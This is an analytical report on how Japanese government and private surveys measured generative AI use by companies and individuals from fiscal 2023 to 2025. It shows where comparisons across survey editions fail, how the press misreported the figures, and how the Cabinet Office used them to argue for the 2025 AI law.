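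The second increase, of 19 points, is much more reliable because the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications kept the same conditions in fiscal 2025 and the share of large companies in the Japanese sample fell slightly. Japan's gap with the United States shrank from 35 points to 14 in a year.

Reported use rose even more steeply, with the share of Japanese companies using generative AI for at least one kind of work going from 55.2% to 86.4%. Both figures leave out respondents who did not know their company's policy, and counting them all as non-users would lower the 86.4% to about 80%. The answer options also changed. In fiscal 2024 the ministry counted companies "currently using" generative AI for business, while in fiscal 2025 respondents could say that employees used it to speed up their own work. Of the 71% who reported use for emails and minutes, half chose that answer. Some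 of the increase may therefore come from the wider definition.

The figure for emails, minutes and documents was 46.8% in fiscal 2023 and 47.3% in fiscal 2024, but the ministry warns in a footnote that it changed its method and that the two can't simply be compared. If the earlier figure covered only companies with a policy and the later one covered a wider group, use probably grew even though the figure barely changed.

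The figures on concerns also can't be compared directly across the surveys. The share concerned about leaks went from 69.9% to 27.6% and then to 46.4%, but in the later surveys respondents chose their concerns from a list, and the list changed. In fiscal 2024 it included costs and not knowing how to use AI effectively, which was the most common concern in Japan at 30.1%. In fiscal 2025 it contained only risks, and leaks came first, ahead of inaccurate output (35.3%) and infringement (31.3%).

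Japanese companies still differed from those in China, the United States and Germany in what they expected from the technology. In fiscal 2025, 61.6% of Japanese companies expected greater efficiency and 32.2% expected better products and services. In the other three countries, better products and services were the most common expectation, chosen by between 54% and 66% of companies. Companies there were also more likely to have experts review AI products and services before launch, at 59.0% in China, 52.5% in the United States and 38.1% in Germany, compared with 26.1% in Japan.

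### Other recent surveys of Japanese companies

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a Japanese public body, surveyed 1,799 companies between April and June 2026. Nearly 80% of those with more than 1,000 employees had adopted AI, according to IPA's *国内企業のDX動向・AI活用動向のポイントを公開* (2026). Among the smallest companies, those with up to about 100 employees, 16.6% had.

For large companies this is close to the ministry's 74.0%, although the ministry asked about policies and IPA about adoption of any kind of AI. For small companies the ministry's figure is much higher, at 58.1% against IPA's 16.6%, partly because the ministry's small companies can have up to 299 employees in industries such as manufacturing. These companies also had to have started digitalising, which excludes the firms least likely to use AI.

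Teikoku Databank, a Japanese credit research company, also found much lower use. Washinmura's *34.5% of Companies Utilize Generative AI; High Effectiveness Realized, but Challenges Remain* (2026) reports its finding that 34.5% of companies used generative AI in their operations. That is half the share with a policy of use in the ministry's survey, and well under half the 86.4% using it for some kind of work. The ministry's figures are therefore best read as describing larger companies that were already digitalising. An earlier Teikoku Databank survey, reported in *Over 60% of Japanese Companies Using or Considering Use of Generative AI*, is easy to confuse with the ministry's survey of individuals because it also found 9.1% use, but among companies.

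IPA and the ministry agree more closely on what companies use AI for. In IPA's survey, 82.5% used it to summarise, translate or proofread and 80.5% to write documents, while 10.9% used it to improve their own products or services. When asked about the results of using AI, 91.6% reported faster or more efficient work and 3.9% reported higher sales or profits.

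## How the press reported the figures and what later editions found

In the white paper's survey of generative AI use, Japan ranked last for both companies and individuals. Jiji Press's story of 5 July 2024 led with the company figures, left the individual figures to its last paragraph, and compared Japan only with the United States and Germany. Arab News, a Saudi newspaper, ran a fuller English version of the same story.

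Other reports began with the figure for individuals. moomoo's *Generative AI usage experience is 9%, a big gap with China* (2024), an English version of a Japanese report from that afternoon, opens with the 9% of individuals who had used generative AI. HCAMag's *Japan lags behind China, U.S. in use of gen AI* (2024), adapted for personnel managers from a Nikkei Asia report, opens with the same figure.

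| Report | Wording for the 9.1% | Reasons for not using it | Interest in future use | Sample size, ages or online panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiji Press | Individuals' rate of use | No | Yes | No |
| Arab News | "Individuals using generative AI" | No | Yes | No |
| HCAMag | "Japanese people using the technology" | Yes | Yes | No |

All three reports described the 9.1% as people who use generative AI, although it includes people who had tried it and stopped. The ministry's wording made this an easy mistake. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Penetration of Digital Technologies* (2024), the English version of Chapter 5, has "Using" in the main text and puts past users in brackets. The Japanese sentence has the same structure, so anyone who cut the brackets changed the meaning. The version on moomoo had the correct wording, "have used". HCAMag was the least accurate, writing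 that 56.3% of China's "population" was using generative AI, when the figure came from 520 members of an online panel.

Arab News also overstated people's interest in using generative AI. It reported that about 70% were "keen" to use the technology for things like searching, but more than half of that group would consider using it for searching only under certain conditions.

HCAMag gives numbers that are missing from the white paper's chart of reasons for not using generative AI. More than 40% did not know how to use it, and almost 40% saw no need for it. HCAMag presents the first figure as a share of all respondents, but the ministry asked only non-users for their reasons. The error makes little difference for Japan, where nine in ten respondents were non-users.

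### The figures in the case for the AI law

The Cabinet Office used the survey to argue for the AI law of 2025. In January of that year it wrote a paper explaining the bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks bills before they go to parliament. The Cabinet Office cited the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' 2024 white paper among its sources. It wrote that people and companies in Japan used AI far less than those in other advanced countries, and that the country could lose its competitiveness if this continued. It also gave low use as a reason for the articles under which the state should use AI itself, so that people can see what it is good for, and companies should use it actively.

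The paper attributes low use mainly to fear of risks such as copyright infringement and to poor understanding of what AI can do and how to use it. The lack of understanding matches what non-users told the ministry. Fear of risks fits companies better than individuals, since few individuals chose leaks, security or safety as a reason.

The Cabinet Office relied on other surveys for the public's fears. In an opinion poll from March and April 2024, about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it felt more anxiety. This doesn't show that anxiety keeps people away, because using AI may reassure people, or less anxious people may try it first. The newest figures from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications suggest that fear is not the main obstacle. Among Japanese respondents who had never used a text generator,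 42.4% said they had no need for one and 38.8% did not know how to use one, but only 10.4% were worried about leaks, security or safety.

A one-page overview of the bill prints the percentages under the heading "Need for the law". It cites the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications survey as showing that 56% of individuals in China were "using" generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States, 35% in Germany and 9% in Japan. It omits the United Kingdom and does not say that the figures include past users. The overview also says that 47% of Japanese companies use generative AI in their work, against 85% in the United States, but these are not shares of all the companies surveyed. Those shares, for the kind of work in question, were about 20% and 67%, so the mistake weakened the government's argument by making the gap look narrower than it was.

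In an interim report on AI rules published on 4 February 2025, the government's AI Strategy Council and a study group also argue that Japan lags in developing and using AI. Their table of AI risks, unlike the one in the white paper, includes people losing control of artificial general intelligence. It lists "none" for existing laws that deal with this risk.

A government target may also be based on the survey figures. The AI law provides for a basic plan, and a draft became public in December 2025. According to thinknablog's *国民の生成AI利用、将来8割 政府の初基本計画案、全容判明* (2025), a blog's translation of a news report, the draft set a goal of raising the share of people using generative AI from about 25% in fiscal 2024 to 50% and eventually 80%. The 25% looks like a rounded version of the ministry's 26.7% for that year, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency quoted in its news item on the draft.

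If the government uses the ministry's survey to measure progress, Japan passed the 50% mark within three months of the draft. The survey would be an undemanding measure, because it counts people who have tried generative AI only once.

### Three surveys, three sets of respondents

The ministry has published three results for individuals. The last two columns leave out teenagers, whom only the newest survey included. The ministry gives the adult figure for Japan, and the others are calculated from its results by age.

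| Country | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2025, aged 20 and over | Comparable rise from fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 58.8% | 52.2% | 25.5 points |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 5.6 points |
| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 75.6% | 71.1% | 11.9 points |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 11.9 points |
| United Kingdom | 39.8% | – | – | – | – |

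The increase from 9.1% to 26.7% is harder to interpret because the ministry changed the question. The fiscal 2023 survey included generative AI as a single item in a list of digital technologies. For the two later surveys, the ministry reports answers for six kinds of generative AI service, each listed with product names such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and counts anyone who had used at least one as a user. Some people who had used ChatGPT may not have recognised it as "generative AI" in the earlier survey, so part of the increase could come from the new wording.

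The oldest age group in the fiscal 2023 survey was "60 and over," but MIC excluded people aged 70 and over from the fiscal 2024 survey. The ministry also dropped the United Kingdom, so later rankings have four countries.

The step from 26.7% to 58.8% has a different problem, the added teenagers, but this one is easy to correct. In January and February 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications surveyed equal numbers of people in each of six age groups in Japan, so the overall result is the plain average of the groups:

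(91.7 + 78.2 + 56.3 + 49.0 + 44.2 + 33.5) / 6 = 58.8

Without the teenagers, it is:

(78.2 + 56.3 + 49.0 + 44.2 + 33.5) / 5 = 52.2

On a comparable basis, the rise is therefore 25.5 points, not 32.1. The margin of error is about four points, so use clearly grew a great deal. The equal-sized age groups also give teenagers too much weight, because their group spans five years and the others span ten. Counting teenagers at half weight would lower the 58.8% to about 56%.

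Adding teenagers also changed the international comparison. It raised Japan's figure by 6.6 points but the American figure by only 1.2, because Americans in their twenties and thirties used generative AI more than teenagers did. In the published figures, Japan was 17 points behind the United States. Among adults the gap was 22 points, down from 42 a year earlier, so Japan was still catching up quickly.

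The breakdown by age shows which groups accounted for the growth. The fiscal 2024 figure for people in their 50s and 60s is calculated from the overall result.

| Age in Japan | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | – | 91.7% | – |
| 20s | 44.7% | 78.2% | 33.5 points |
| 30s | 23.8% | 56.3% | 32.5 points |
| 40s | 29.6% | 49.0% | 19.4 points |
| 50s and 60s | 17.7% | 38.9% | 21.2 points |

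### How often people use it

The newest survey also measures how many of those who have tried generative AI use it regularly, which the 9.1% figure did not show. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked only users how often they used it. Multiplying the percentage who gave each answer by the share of users gives the figures for all respondents.

| Country | Ever used | At least once a week | Almost every day |
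|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 59% | 38% | 18% |
| United States | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Germany | 76% | 58% | 34% |
| China | 94% | 81% | 40% |

Japan is further behind the United States in near-daily use of generative AI than in the share of people who have ever used it. Americans were 1.3 times as likely as Japanese respondents to have ever used it, but twice as likely to use it almost every day. Of the Japanese respondents who had ever used it, 5.1% had not used it in the past year.

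In the United States, 75.6% of respondents had used some kind of generative AI, but only 65.4% had used a text generator. About one American user in seven had therefore used AI to make pictures, music, code or something else, but never text, compared with about one in fifteen in Japan. The American result is again odd, though possible. Some people may have misunderstood the categories, or said yes too readily, as respondents abroad seemed to do in the fiscal 2023 survey.

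### Other surveys of use in Japan

A much larger survey supports the 2026 result. The Cabinet Office's consumer commission screened 30,001 people aged 10 and over online in February 2026, and 55% had used generative AI, according to Koiwai's *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (小岩井, 2026). Another 29% knew of it but had not used it, and 16% did not know of it. The 55% falls between the ministry's 52.2% for adults and its 58.8% with teenagers, though the commission also included children from the age of 10 and people over 70. Both surveys were online, so their agreement is weak evidence about people who don't answer web questionnaires.

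For the year before, Nomura Research Institute found that 61% of Japanese people were aware of generative AI but only 9% had used it, as Digital Watch's *Japan’s AI adoption lags behind global trends* reports. This 9% is a separate result from the ministry's similar figure of 9.1%. The institute published its finding in January 2025, and the respondents were aged 15 to 79, according to Koiwai's *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026).

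That same month the ministry began the survey that produced 26.7%. The wider age range explains only a little of the difference. Even if the ministry had added a group of people in their 70s, none of whom had ever used generative AI, its figure would still have been about 22%. Growth in use between the two surveys may explain some of the rest. Even so, the level of use in Japan around the end of 2024 is much less certain than the level in early 2026.

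### How outlets reported the later editions

Coverage of the 2025 edition was mostly more careful to present the figure as the share of people who had ever used generative AI. MLex's *Japan's AI adoption falls behind global peers, says telecom regulator* (2025) and SoraNews24, an English-language site about Japan, both reported that 26.7% had used it. APP's *Japan lagging in generative AI use with 26.7% adoption in FY 2024* (2025), a story from the Japanese news agency Kyodo, said people "had used such tools in fiscal 2024", which sounds like use within one year, but the question had no time limit. The story did include the two main reasons for not using generative AI.

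SoraNews24 made a different mistake by giving 49.7% as "usage by business", when it was the share of companies with a policy of using generative AI. It also highlighted that people in their 30s used generative AI less than those in their 40s. With 206 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference, and a year later the order had reversed.

Coverage in July 2026 focused on the doubling of use and Japan's remaining gap with other countries. MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026) mentioned both. Guancha, a Chinese news site, reported figures from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications via the Japanese broadcaster NHK, under a headline contrasting the doubled rate with a wide gap to China. It called the 58.8% a usage rate without mentioning past users or the teenagers newly added to the survey. It also left out that Japan's increase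 was the largest of the four countries. Its reporting on companies was more accurate than much of the 2024 coverage because it correctly described the 68.9% as companies planning to use generative AI.

Koiwai, a Japanese science reporter, gave readers the most help with the numbers. He explained that the respondents came from an online panel, gave the sample sizes and ages, warned that the results were not directly comparable, and quoted the 52.2% figure. But a few of his figures are wrong. He wrote that 32.5% of Chinese users use generative AI almost every day, when the correct figure was 42.5%. This error makes Japan's 29.9% look nearly equal to China's share.

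He also credited much of the doubling to people under 30. But the earlier survey did not include teenagers, so they account for none of the comparable rise. People in their 20s contributed 6.7 of the 25.5 points, slightly more than those in their 30s, and people aged 40 and over contributed almost half.
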